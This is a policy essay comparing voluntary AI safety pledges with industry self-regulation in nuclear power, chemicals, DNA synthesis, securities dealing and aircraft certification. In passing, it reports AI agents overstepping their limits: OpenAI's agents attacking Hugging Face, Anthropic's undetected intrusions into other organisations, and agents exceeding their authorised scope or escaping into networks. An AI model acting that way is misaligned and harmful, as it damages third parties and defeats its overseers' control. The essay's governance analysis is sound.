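In November six countries and ten AI companies backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security". The countries are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the companies include Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral and OpenAI, according to BetaKit. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warning of danger and shut systems down when something goes wrong. Signatories also agreed to disclose the capabilities and risks of frontier models and to develop common technical standards.

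The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to shut systems down, but two of their largest competitors have not. That may be to their credit, but it recreates the competitive problem that led Anthropic to drop its pause pledge.

BetaKit points out that it is not yet clear how anyone will enforce the commitments. One possible route in Europe is the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. Under the directive, a company misleads consumers if it advertises that it is bound by a code of conduct and then breaks a firm, verifiable commitment in that code, provided the breach is likely to affect a purchase. French, Finnish and Dutch authorities apply the directive, and Norway has adopted the same rules. A promise to allow "some" testing is probably too vague to qualify. A promise to warn governments within 48 hours would be a much better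 candidate, but the signatories have not made one.

### Auditors and whistleblowers

Auditors can detect breaches that no outsider would see, but their independence depends on who hires them. The best evidence comes from an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, published in 2013 by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

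Under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. AI auditors may care more about their reputations, since there are few of them and journalists read their reports. But an auditor with only six possible clients will be reluctant to offend one. The signatories could fix much of this without a new law by paying auditors from a common fund and letting a third party assign them.

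California has begun to regulate AI auditing with two 2026 laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which on the state's usual timetable take effect on 1 January 2027. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let people report auditors' misconduct. The original SB 813 went further. It would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and developers who passed would have gained some protection against injury lawsuits. That protection would have given developers a real incentive to accept an audit, but it would have been dangerous if the certifying bodies competed for customers by being lenient.

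The FTC's interest in METR could help or harm outside evaluation. Evaluators hold records that would let the agency check a developer's account of an incident, and Axios reports that the FTC intends to send demands to outside AI organisations. But a developer that expects an evaluator's notes to reach the FTC may let the evaluator see less. Financial auditors face the same problem, and part of the solution is that companies above a certain size must be audited.

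Whistleblowers are often the first to know about a security problem. Staff at OpenAI raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face attack, and executives pressed for faster testing, according to New York Times reporting that Duball summarises. An outside auditor who arrived in August would have learned of these concerns too late to prevent the attack.

SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the law, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. But it mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so it could leave out an engineer who notices a problem by accident. The law also pays whistleblowers nothing. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, pays them 10 to 30% of what it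 collects when penalties exceed $1 million. A similar reward might encourage AI employees to report, since those with valuable shares and scarce, well-paid jobs give up a great deal by speaking out.

### Insurers and investors

An insurer that covers companies' accidents has a reason to inspect the companies first and to charge careless ones more. American steam-boiler insurers did this in the nineteenth century, and their inspectors could refuse to cover a dangerous boiler. An insurer could similarly ask a frontier developer to prove that it had isolated its test environments.

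Insurers can enforce a voluntary commitment only if the company would otherwise have to pay for the damage. Gabriel Weil and Mackenzie Arnold argue in comments published by LawAI (2025) that insurance complements clear liability but cannot replace it. If nobody knows whether a developer is liable for what its agents do, the insurer cannot set a sensible price. In late 2025, several large insurers asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary policies, according to the Financial Times. A refusal to insure can be a sanction, but a developer with tens of billions of dollars in cash can operate without a policy, while a small company that uses its models may not be able to.

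When Anthropic listed its shares in November, investors gained a new power to bring claims over its safety statements. If a listed company makes a materially false statement about safety, shareholders who bought at an inflated price can sue, and so can the SEC. Facebook paid the SEC $100 million in 2019 for describing the misuse of users' data as only a possibility when it knew the misuse had already happened. Anthropic's prospectus warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and Duball quotes a passage from it about harm from models' growing autonomy. Such warnings will make it harder for shareholders to bring claims later, unless something the company described as a risk had already occurred.

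Few investors seem eager to enforce voluntary commitments. About a week after California sued OpenAI, users of the trading forum Stocktwits were "bullish" about the company and "extremely bullish" about Anthropic, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*. Amateur traders are a poor guide to what pension funds think. But shareholders generally sue after the share price falls, and a broken promise that speeds up a release is more likely to raise the price. Anthropic's ordinary shareholders also could not outvote its founders.

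### Whether public pledges are enough

Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, considers the Accord a positive step. He argues in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026) that public pledges give the FTC grounds to act when a company breaks them, though he thinks other questions remain open. This approach appeals to people who worry that legislators would pass bad rules that are hard to change. Companies can adjust their promises as the technology changes, and the regulator needs no new powers and punishes only dishonesty. The approach depends on companies publishing their pledges, and Londoño has been consistent on this point, having earlier faulted a White House testing framework for being both voluntary and unpublished, according to the Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño*.

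Critics think self-regulation falls far short. Senator Elizabeth Warren called it "a recipe for disaster", as quoted in Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that reducing the risks would take "robust legal liability", regulation and an end to the race between developers. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that government must set the standards because developers have backslid on their own standards, and that penalties "cannot be subject to political whims".

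Londoño is right on the narrow point that voluntary promises can have legal force, and the critics go too far if they mean to deny it. California was in court within about four months of the Hugging Face attack, relying partly on OpenAI's public statements. The Accord's deadlines will give regulators several more statements that are either true or false.

His argument is weaker on the promises that matter most. A company can escape a deception claim by promising little or by announcing a change beforehand. The FTC also has to find out about a breach, which for most safety tests means waiting for an incident or a whistleblower, and then be willing to act. According to Baker Botts, Ferguson has warned that large companies may use safety rules to shut out competitors. That concern is reasonable, but a future chairman could use it to justify ignoring broken promises.

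Mark Meador, an FTC commissioner, thinks self-regulation can work if a neutral third party has the industry's support and enough authority to deal with complaints, including by referring them to the FTC. This would be better than a bare pledge or waiting for new legislation. His example in AdExchanger's *Hot Takes From FTC Commissioner Mark Meador On Cookies* is the National Advertising Division, which reviews advertisers' claims and refers companies to the FTC if they refuse to change misleading ones. He adds that such a body must not become a place for collusion or a way for large firms to exclude new ones. The standards body that developers are planning could take on this role, but only if it can receive complaints from outsiders and publish its decisions.

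The FTC could also make some voluntary promises binding without waiting for Congress. If its investigation ends in a settlement, it could write specific commitments into the order, such as outside audits and prompt notice to victims. The developer could not then withdraw them on its own, and each violation would carry a penalty. The order would bind only companies the FTC had caught, so a rival with equally weak safeguards that had avoided enforcement could still abandon its promises.

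## Industries that wrote their own safety rules: nuclear power, chemicals and DNA synthesis

An FTC order binds one company, but some older industries tried to bind all their members by writing common safety rules and policing one another. American nuclear operators did this quite successfully, although they had the backing of a strong regulator. Chemical manufacturers relied mostly on persuasion, and members of their programme seem to have cut pollution no faster than other firms. Companies that make DNA to order began screening their customers before any law required it, and the largest American ones now want such a law.

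### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a stuck valve and several operator mistakes caused a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania to partly melt. Little radiation escaped, but the accident threatened the future of every company that owned a reactor. By the end of the year these companies had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to write operating standards and inspect plants. Every American company that ran a nuclear plant joined.

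In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees draws on well over a hundred interviews and judges the results a surprising success. Rees describes safety practices before the accident as appalling. The title refers to the risk the owners shared. A second meltdown might have led Congress to close plants everywhere, so a careful company could lose its investment through another company's carelessness. Since the 1970s, if an accident at any American reactor causes more damage than its own insurance covers, federal law has also required the owners of all the others to help pay.

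INPO's inspections worked roughly like this:

1. A team that included experienced staff on loan from other companies spent about two weeks at a plant, watching people work.
2. The team took its findings to the plant's managers and the company's chief executive, who had to reply with a plan for fixing each problem.
3. INPO rated the plant from 1 (best) to 5.
4. Once a year INPO's president showed the assembled chief executives how every plant had scored, by name.

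INPO did not publish the ratings, so plant staff could admit faults without seeing them reported in the press. A chief executive with a bad score still had to face the people whose opinion he probably valued most. The utilities' mutual insurer also required its customers to belong to INPO and considered the ratings when it set premiums. Because most utilities had regional monopolies, good operators could help bad ones without losing customers.

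Peer pressure failed at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant. INPO criticised it repeatedly during the 1980s, but its owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, did not fix the problems. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, received a tip that control-room operators were sleeping on duty. A week later it ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then became bolder. In January 1988 its president, Zack Pate, told the company that its senior management was at fault and its recovery plan inadequate. The company's chairman and president left within months, and the plant stayed shut for about two years.

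INPO had recognised a bad plant years before the regulator, the NRC, closed it, but could not make the owner act. The owner took INPO's criticism much more seriously once it was losing money on an idle plant and needed the NRC's permission to restart it. INPO has also used the regulator deliberately. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), which quotes Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", reports that INPO has twice shown one of its plant assessments to the NRC, and that in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown.

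### How much of the improvement came from INPO

American plants improved after 1980. The typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than two by 1990. Such shutdowns protect the reactor, but frequent ones are a sign of faulty equipment or poor operation. Average output also rose, from 56% of capacity in 1980 to 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000.

The output figures are weaker evidence for INPO than they look. In 1980 many reactors were out of service for changes that the NRC had required after the Three Mile Island accident. In 1978, before the accident, average output had been about 65% of capacity, a level the industry had barely passed by 1990. Most of the later gain came as states opened their electricity markets and large companies bought up plants. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that these changes were associated with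 a 10% improvement in operating performance.

The fall in unplanned shutdowns is better evidence, because it came early and INPO had worked on the problem directly, but the NRC was tightening its rules at the same time. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* gives much of the credit for nuclear safety to protest movements, new regulations and tougher enforcement. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* credits both federal officials and the industry. Comparing INPO's members with non-members can't settle the question, because every operator was a member.

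Secrecy also makes INPO's work hard to judge. A consumer group sued the NRC for copies of reports that INPO had given the agency in confidence, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold them. Ten years later, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage in time. INPO probably made American reactors safer, but it is hard to say by how much, and its record provides little evidence about what an industry can do without a regulator.

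### Chemicals after Bhopal

In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In the United States, the share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that was mandatory for all its members, which numbered about 180 companies by the late 1990s.

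Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. For example, each company had to run a waste-reduction programme, but could choose how much waste to cut and how. Companies graded their own progress every year and sent the results, signed by the chief executive, to the association. No outsider had to check them. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

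Supporters expected the programme to work through meetings, embarrassment and shared advice. King and Lenox tested this with the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which plants must report their emissions of listed chemicals. They studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

The study weighted each chemical by its danger, because counting only pounds of pollution would have been misleading. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. The study then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and measured how far actual emissions were above or below the prediction. A plant counted as improving if its emissions fell relative to those of similar plants.

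In the main estimate for whole firms, members improved more slowly than non-members by 0.045 standard deviations a year, a small but statistically significant difference. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with its own record over time, the difference was no longer significant, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. This is a good reason not to conclude that membership made firms worse, but none of these estimates shows members improving faster.

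They also measured how the yearly rate of reduction in total toxic emissions changed after the programme began. The table shows the change for each group in percentage points a year, calculated here by adding their coefficients.

| Method | Non-members | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | +10.8 | +1.7 |
| Firms, each compared with its own record | +11.9 | +1.1 |
| Plants | +13.1 | +5.7 |
| Plants, each compared with its own record | +19.3 | +10.7 |

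King and Lenox conclude that members were improving no faster than before. The firm-level results fit this conclusion, but the plant-level results suggest that members did speed up somewhat. In all four rows, though, non-members sped up significantly more. The whole industry nearly halved its toxicity-weighted emissions over the decade, so a company could truthfully advertise both its membership and its falling pollution even if membership had not caused the decline. Many firms, members or not, may have improved because they were ashamed of their figures in the public inventory.

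Dirtier firms were also more likely to join. King and Lenox suggest that shared membership can act as a "smoke screen", because outsiders find it harder to tell careful members from careless ones. Without inspection or expulsion, a careless firm benefits from the others' reputation while doing little to earn it.

In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger studied 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms over a longer period, from 1988 to 2001, and tried to correct for differences between the firms that joined and those that didn't. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, compared with statistically similar plants owned by non-members. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equaled nearly four years of that decline. This is a stronger claim than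 King and Lenox's, and it depends more on how well the correction worked.

But in a second paper that year, the same two economists estimated that membership in Responsible Care prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of nearly 70%. The two papers' findings are compatible because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and may kill its workers, which gave members good reason to take the safety advice seriously, while the harm from routine pollution falls mostly on other people. If AI developers behave similarly, industry rules should do more to stop agents from escaping into a company's own network than to stop customers from using a model to make a weapon.

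The industry replied in 2002 that the evidence was out of date. It had replaced the old codes with a new management system and introduced a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). It later also required members to hire outside auditors to certify the management system. King claims in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that his research with Lenox helped the programme fulfil its promise.

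The evidence that certification reduced pollution is much weaker than the evidence that the uncertified programme failed to. Certifiers mainly check whether a company has a proper system for managing its risks, and a company can have one and still pollute heavily. Members also chose and paid their own certifiers. *Environmental Ethics*, by a former member of the association's Public Advisory Panel, gives another reason for scepticism. The association abolished the panel in 2000 and its successor in 2006, so the public lost a way to question the industry while formal audits were increasing.

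### The scientists who met at Asilomar

In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to voluntarily postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew how dangerous the results might be. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the estimated risk, and to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this agreement into guidelines that bound the institutions it funded.

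As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to the pause. It is the best example of a voluntary halt to promising research, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. The researchers belonged to a small profession, relied on the same few public funders and had no products on the market. An AI developer with shareholders and large computing bills has much more to lose by stopping. The meeting also focused on accidents and largely left out biological weapons, which are the main reason for screening DNA orders today.

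### DNA made to order

Laboratories can order a particular stretch of DNA online. The supplier assembles it chemically from a sequence the customer sends, without needing a sample of the original organism. This is very useful for medicine, but it also means that someone without access to a dangerous virus might try to buy parts of one.

Several suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to deal with this. Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron's *Sequence screening* describes the consortium as an independent, industry-led group that develops a standard protocol for screening orders. In outline, a member

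1. compares the ordered sequence, and any protein it could produce, with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins;
2. has a specialist examine any close match, since dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless ones;
3. checks who the customer is and whether the order makes sense for that customer's work;
4. refuses or reports orders that remain suspicious, and keeps records.

The members have long estimated that they hold about 80% of the world's capacity for making genes. That is impressive coverage for a voluntary scheme but a poor measure of safety, because somebody looking for dangerous DNA needs only one careless supplier. In nuclear power, if one reactor owner in five had refused to join INPO, the other owners' reactors would still have been safer. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* estimates that about 34% of the world's suppliers are in China,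 where an American rule would not reach most of them.

Screening also puts a company at a disadvantage on price. In a hypothetical example, an order sells for $100, of which $10 is profit, and screening costs $3. A rival that skips screening can charge $97 and still make the same $10. If cheaper chemistry then brings the price down to $30, the same $3 becomes a tenth of the price. The government accepts that this problem is real. The preamble to its newest screening policy notes that responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

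Even suppliers that screen make mistakes. When researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised test orders, most of the suppliers tested, including consortium members, shipped material they should have stopped. Other researchers found in 2025 that some protein designs altered by AI could get past screening software in computer tests. Screening companies released fixes before the researchers published their paper, as Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* recounts. The industry responded well in that case, but only because outsiders had looked for the flaw.

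Publishing a list of suppliers that failed a test would put pressure on them, but it would also tell attackers where to order. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. They include policies that keep bad actors uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through, more than 80% of companies screening both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers catching dangerous sequences in realistic tests. An industry that has to keep its worst failures secret can't rely on its customers to punish them, so it needs somebody who can see the test results in confidence and act on them.

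### From voluntary screening to a condition of funding

The American government took 16 years to move from advice on DNA synthesis screening to a rule with penalties. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces the steps. The government published voluntary guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023. The Biden administration then made screening a condition of federal research funding. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace that framework within 90 days. The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

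Under the new policy, anyone who takes federal money for life-sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must check its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. It must also screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with software that NIST has verified. NIST will test both the software and the suppliers. The full rules apply from October 2027.

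The penalties are much harsher than anything the consortium could impose. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years. NTI points out that one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. This gives universities a strong reason to watch their own laboratories, much as reactor owners had reason to watch one another, though here the government created the shared risk deliberately.

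Under the new US policy on synthetic DNA, private customers can still buy from uncertified suppliers. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, reports that Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomes the policy but criticises this gap and some vague wording. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University adds that the policy does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use. Drew Endy of Stanford University worries that NIST has a lot to do in little time, without guaranteed funding.

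Two bipartisan bills in Congress would go further, but neither had become law by mid-November. One, from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would make every supplier that sells to American customers screen its orders, with audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes a June open letter in which leaders of American DNA makers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI asked for a law of this kind. The DNA makers' request is more persuasive than the AI executives' because the law would bind the DNA makers themselves, while its burden would fall mostly on companies outside the AI industry.

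The DNA synthesis companies that support mandatory screening also stand to gain from it, since a law would remove the price advantage of rivals that don't screen, and small suppliers may find certification expensive. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) includes regulatory capture among the risks. This is a reason to write the standards carefully and test suppliers impartially, but a weak reason to leave screening voluntary, because the companies with the most experience of the voluntary scheme think it isn't enough.

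### Five conditions and how AI developers compare

INPO had several advantages that the other two programmes wholly or partly lacked. The table compares these advantages with the position of frontier developers at the end of 2026.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Chemicals | DNA synthesis | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members suffer from one another's failures | Strongly | Through the industry's reputation | Partly | Partly, but they also compete |
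| Few members, and nobody important outside | Yes | No, most firms were outside | No | Few members, but important rivals outside |
| Somebody can see breaches | Yes, through inspections | Emissions yes, compliance with the codes hardly | Only by testing suppliers | Rarely, and often late |
| Expulsion hurts | Yes, through insurance | Little sign of it | Not from the consortium; from 2027, losing certification will | No |
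| A state can step in | Yes, by closing a plant | Yes, but not to enforce the codes | For federally funded buyers | Yes, but unpredictably |

AI developers share some of the consequences of an accident. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the whole industry came under more scrutiny, and the FTC sent demands to Anthropic as well as OpenAI. A disaster that killed many people would probably lead to severe rules for all developers. But after a smaller accident, customers can also move to a competitor. Anthropic's stock market listing, for example, went well only three days after California sued OpenAI. In nuclear power, by contrast, a reactor owner in Georgia could not win customers from a plant in Pennsylvania that had an accident. Utilities could often pass the cost of safety on to their customers, whereas a developer that spends an extra month on tests may lose its lead.

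The leading developers are few enough for their chief executives to meet in one room, as INPO's did. Only six companies signed the Accord, but many capable developers are outside it, including Chinese companies and firms that publish their model weights. A company can prevent its own agents from breaking into hospitals whatever its rivals do, but refusing to help with a dangerous biology request does less good when a similar open-weight model will answer it, a weakness AI shares with DNA synthesis.

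INPO's inspectors knew what a well-run control room looked like, and they could count unplanned shutdowns. AI evaluators have less agreed experience to draw on and can observe much less. Some of Anthropic's intrusions into other organisations went unnoticed for about three months. Developers could copy part of INPO's method fairly cheaply by agreeing on a few measures, such as the number of times agents exceed their authorised scope per million tasks, and letting an outside body check the records. That body could show all the chief executives how their companies compared, even if it did not publish the results. But private results would not help customers, and a company could ignore a poor score, as Philadelphia Electric did.

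A developer would lose very little if the other developers expelled it from an industry body. It would keep its customers, its computers and probably its insurance. Cloud companies or chip makers could in theory refuse to supply an expelled developer, but some of them invest in developers or compete with them, and a boycott would raise serious questions under competition law. King and Lenox note that this law already limits how far trade associations can punish their members. A safer way to penalize expelled developers would be for the government to buy only from certified ones, as it now does indirectly with synthetic DNA.

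*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, examines seven American security regimes, including nuclear and chemical ones, and compares four possible arrangements for protecting AI systems. It rates each arrangement on the security it would achieve and the likelihood that companies would comply. Self-regulation is rated "low" on both, industry-led certification "medium-low", a system tied to federal purchasing "medium", and standards enforced by government "high". Government enforcement would also burden companies most. The ratings are judgements rather than measured results, but they fit the history of Responsible Care well.

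The US government can threaten AI developers, as it showed when it forced Fable 5 off the market in June. The NRC's threat to close nuclear plants was more predictable, which made it useful to INPO, because an owner that ran its plant well could expect to keep it open. The Commerce Department did not publish what Anthropic had to do to avoid an export-control letter, so no industry body could have offered its members a reliable way to avoid one. Congress has tied private rules more closely to public authority in securities dealing and aircraft certification, though the regulator can then come to trust the industry too much.

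Developers therefore meet none of the five conditions as fully as nuclear operators did. Two of the conditions would be easier to change than the rest, because companies can open themselves to inspection without waiting for anyone else, and a government can publish the standard it will enforce.

### Why three industries are weak evidence

Only INPO is a fairly clear success, and it met all five conditions. Perhaps shared fate and a strong regulator explain nearly all of that success and the number of members hardly mattered. Three cases are too few to separate the effects of five possible causes. The conditions are plausible mainly because there are sensible reasons why each would help and because King and Lenox, among others, found a similar pattern.

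Researchers also study some industries more than others. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only where citizens and governments thought the industry was unsafe, untrustworthy or out of control. Industries with good informal habits may never have needed a code, and schemes that collapsed within a year or two leave few records. The nuclear and chemical programmes each followed a famous disaster, when companies, regulators and the public were all trying harder anyway. Frontier developers made their first promises before any comparable disaster, so they may have felt less pressure to keep them.

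Companies choose whether to join a voluntary safety programme, so comparing members with non-members in the same industry can make the programme look better or worse than it is. Heavily polluting chemical firms were more likely to join Responsible Care, which could hide any benefit the programme had. In AI, the companies most interested in safety may join first, which would make even a useless programme look effective. Members of the Frontier Model Forum disclosed far more about their White House commitments than other companies did, but they might have done so without the Forum.

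A change of rules within one industry can provide better evidence than a comparison of several industries. Under the DNA policy, suppliers must meet the new standard by October 2027 if they want federally funded customers, but not if they sell only to private ones. Researchers working with NIST could send both groups the same kinds of test orders before and after that date, and publish each group's average without naming the suppliers that failed. If the suppliers that had to meet the standard improved much more than the others, that would be good evidence for attaching penalties to rules that an industry first wrote for itself.

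## Self-regulation under a public regulator: securities dealers and aircraft makers

In delegated self-regulation, a public regulator can overrule the industry's own body. INPO came close to this, but its ties to the nuclear regulator were mostly informal. Congress has written delegated self-regulation into law for securities dealers, whose own association polices them, and for aircraft makers, whose employees can approve parts of a new design on the government's behalf. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have modelled their planned AI standards body on the securities dealers' association, but they now seem to be leaving out the government.

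### A dealers' association with legal powers

Congress created the SEC in 1934, after the Wall Street crash. The stock exchanges already disciplined their own members, but thousands of dealers traded "over the counter" (directly with customers and one another), and the SEC had too few staff to watch them all. The Maloney Act of 1938 let these dealers form an association that would write rules and punish members, as long as it registered with the SEC, which could cancel its rules and reverse its penalties. William O. Douglas, who then led the SEC, compared the government's role to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered in 1939.

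Membership was formally voluntary, but a dealer who stayed out could hardly compete, because members gave one another wholesale discounts and charged outsiders the full public price. Without the Maloney Act, this pricing agreement would have invited an antitrust suit. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for nearly all dealers who served the public.

NASD had launched the Nasdaq stock market in 1971. It therefore owned a market and also policed the dealers who made their money there.

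### The missing odd eighths

Nasdaq dealers bought shares at one quoted price, sold them at a higher one, and kept the difference, called the spread, as income. Prices then moved in eighths of a dollar. The economists William Christie and Paul Schultz looked at the 1991 quotes for 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks and found that for 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never used odd eighths such as 1/8 or 3/8. If every quote falls on an even eighth, the spread can't be smaller than 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at the same quotes would lose at least $250, compared with $125 if the spread were one eighth. Prices for similar stocks on the older exchanges covered the full range of eighths. In their 1994 paper, Christie and Schultz raised the possibility that the dealers were tacitly colluding.

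Newspapers reported the findings on 26 and 27 May 1994. On 27 May, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began using odd eighths much more often, and spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. The same happened with Apple on the next trading day. Some economists, including the Nobel laureate Merton Miller, argued that prices naturally cluster on round fractions, as they do in many markets. But that doesn't explain why dealers in these four stocks changed their habits just as the press reported the findings.

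In 1996 the SEC published its own investigation, which found that dealers had followed a pricing convention and that traders who broke it got angry calls from other dealers. NASD had seen signs of the problem by 1990 but had not properly investigated, and the dealers had too much influence over what it pursued. It had meanwhile actively disciplined the dealers' rivals, firms whose customers used Nasdaq's automatic system to profit from dealers' slow quotes.

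The SEC always had ample legal power over NASD, but it did not act on the spreads until two academics found the pattern in ordinary price records. Outsiders could catch the dealers because every quote was recorded, but there is no comparable public record of an AI developer's decision to shorten a safety test.

The SEC censured NASD and made it spend $100 million over five years on better supervision. The dealers paid about $1 billion to settle investors' claims. NASD moved its regulatory staff into a separate subsidiary, gave people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its governing boards, and later sold Nasdaq. It would probably not have made these substantial reforms so quickly if the SEC had been unable to insist on them.

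### FINRA's powers and their limits

In 2007 NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). It works roughly like this:

1. FINRA drafts a rule, and the SEC publishes it for comment and approves or rejects it.
2. Examiners inspect member firms and can demand documents and testimony.
3. If a firm contests a charge, a panel hears the case and can fine, suspend or expel the firm.
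4. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, then to a federal court.

Thomas (2026) writes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that the SEC can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" FINRA's rules on its own initiative, though it rarely edits them. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

Expulsion is a serious threat because a brokerage that serves the public can hardly operate outside FINRA. The threat is more credible against a small firm than against JPMorgan Chase, whose closure would hurt millions of customers. Large firms are usually fined instead. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, argues that the fines are too low and that some big brokerages find it cheaper to pay a few million dollars now and then than to comply fully (Kahn 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*). In 2021 FINRA imposed its largest fine up to then, $57 million, on the trading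 app Robinhood. That was about three weeks of Robinhood's 2020 revenue. Anthropic earned $57 million roughly every 11 hours in the first nine months of 2026.

FINRA has also been slow to use its milder power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" as a warning to investors. According to an analysis by the consultancy SLCG that Kahn cites, FINRA labelled no firms in the first year, although public records suggested that at least 13 were suitable. SLCG advises law firms in securities disputes, so it has some interest in finding fault, but FINRA's failure to label any firm is still hard to defend.

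The current constitutional challenge comes from Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage that FINRA tried to expel through a fast procedure. Alpine argued that a private body can't hold such power without government control. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine before the SEC could review the decision, because expulsion would probably destroy the firm before any appeal. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025. The appeals court ruling was preliminary and left most of FINRA's powers in place, so the larger constitutional argument remains open.

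The doctrine behind Alpine's case, private nondelegation, limits how independent a compulsory industry body can be. As Thomas explains, such a body's rules cannot take effect without the government's approval. A purely voluntary body largely avoids this problem because it exercises no public power, but that also means nobody has to obey it.

### Boeing engineers who acted for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new aircraft design meets its safety rules. It has never had enough engineers to check everything, so for decades it has let selected people in the industry do some of the checking. The individual engineers who did this work once reported to the FAA, although the manufacturer paid them. Under a newer system, which Boeing adopted in 2009, the company runs a unit of authorised employees who approve tests and documents for the FAA. Boeing's unit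 had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that supervised it had fewer than 50 staff. By late 2016 the FAA had handed Boeing 79 of the 91 certification plans for its new 737 MAX.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down based on readings from one sensor at a time. Bad sensor readings set off the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the pilots lost control. The crashes killed 346 people, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft.

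The House Transportation Committee published the fullest account of the certification in September 2020. Boeing had strong commercial reasons to present MCAS as a minor change, since airlines wanted to avoid retraining pilots. It had agreed to take $1 million off the price of each aircraft for Southwest Airlines if the MAX needed simulator training. Several findings bear directly on delegation:

- In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the outcome catastrophic. At least four of Boeing's authorised employees knew of this, and the FAA was never told.
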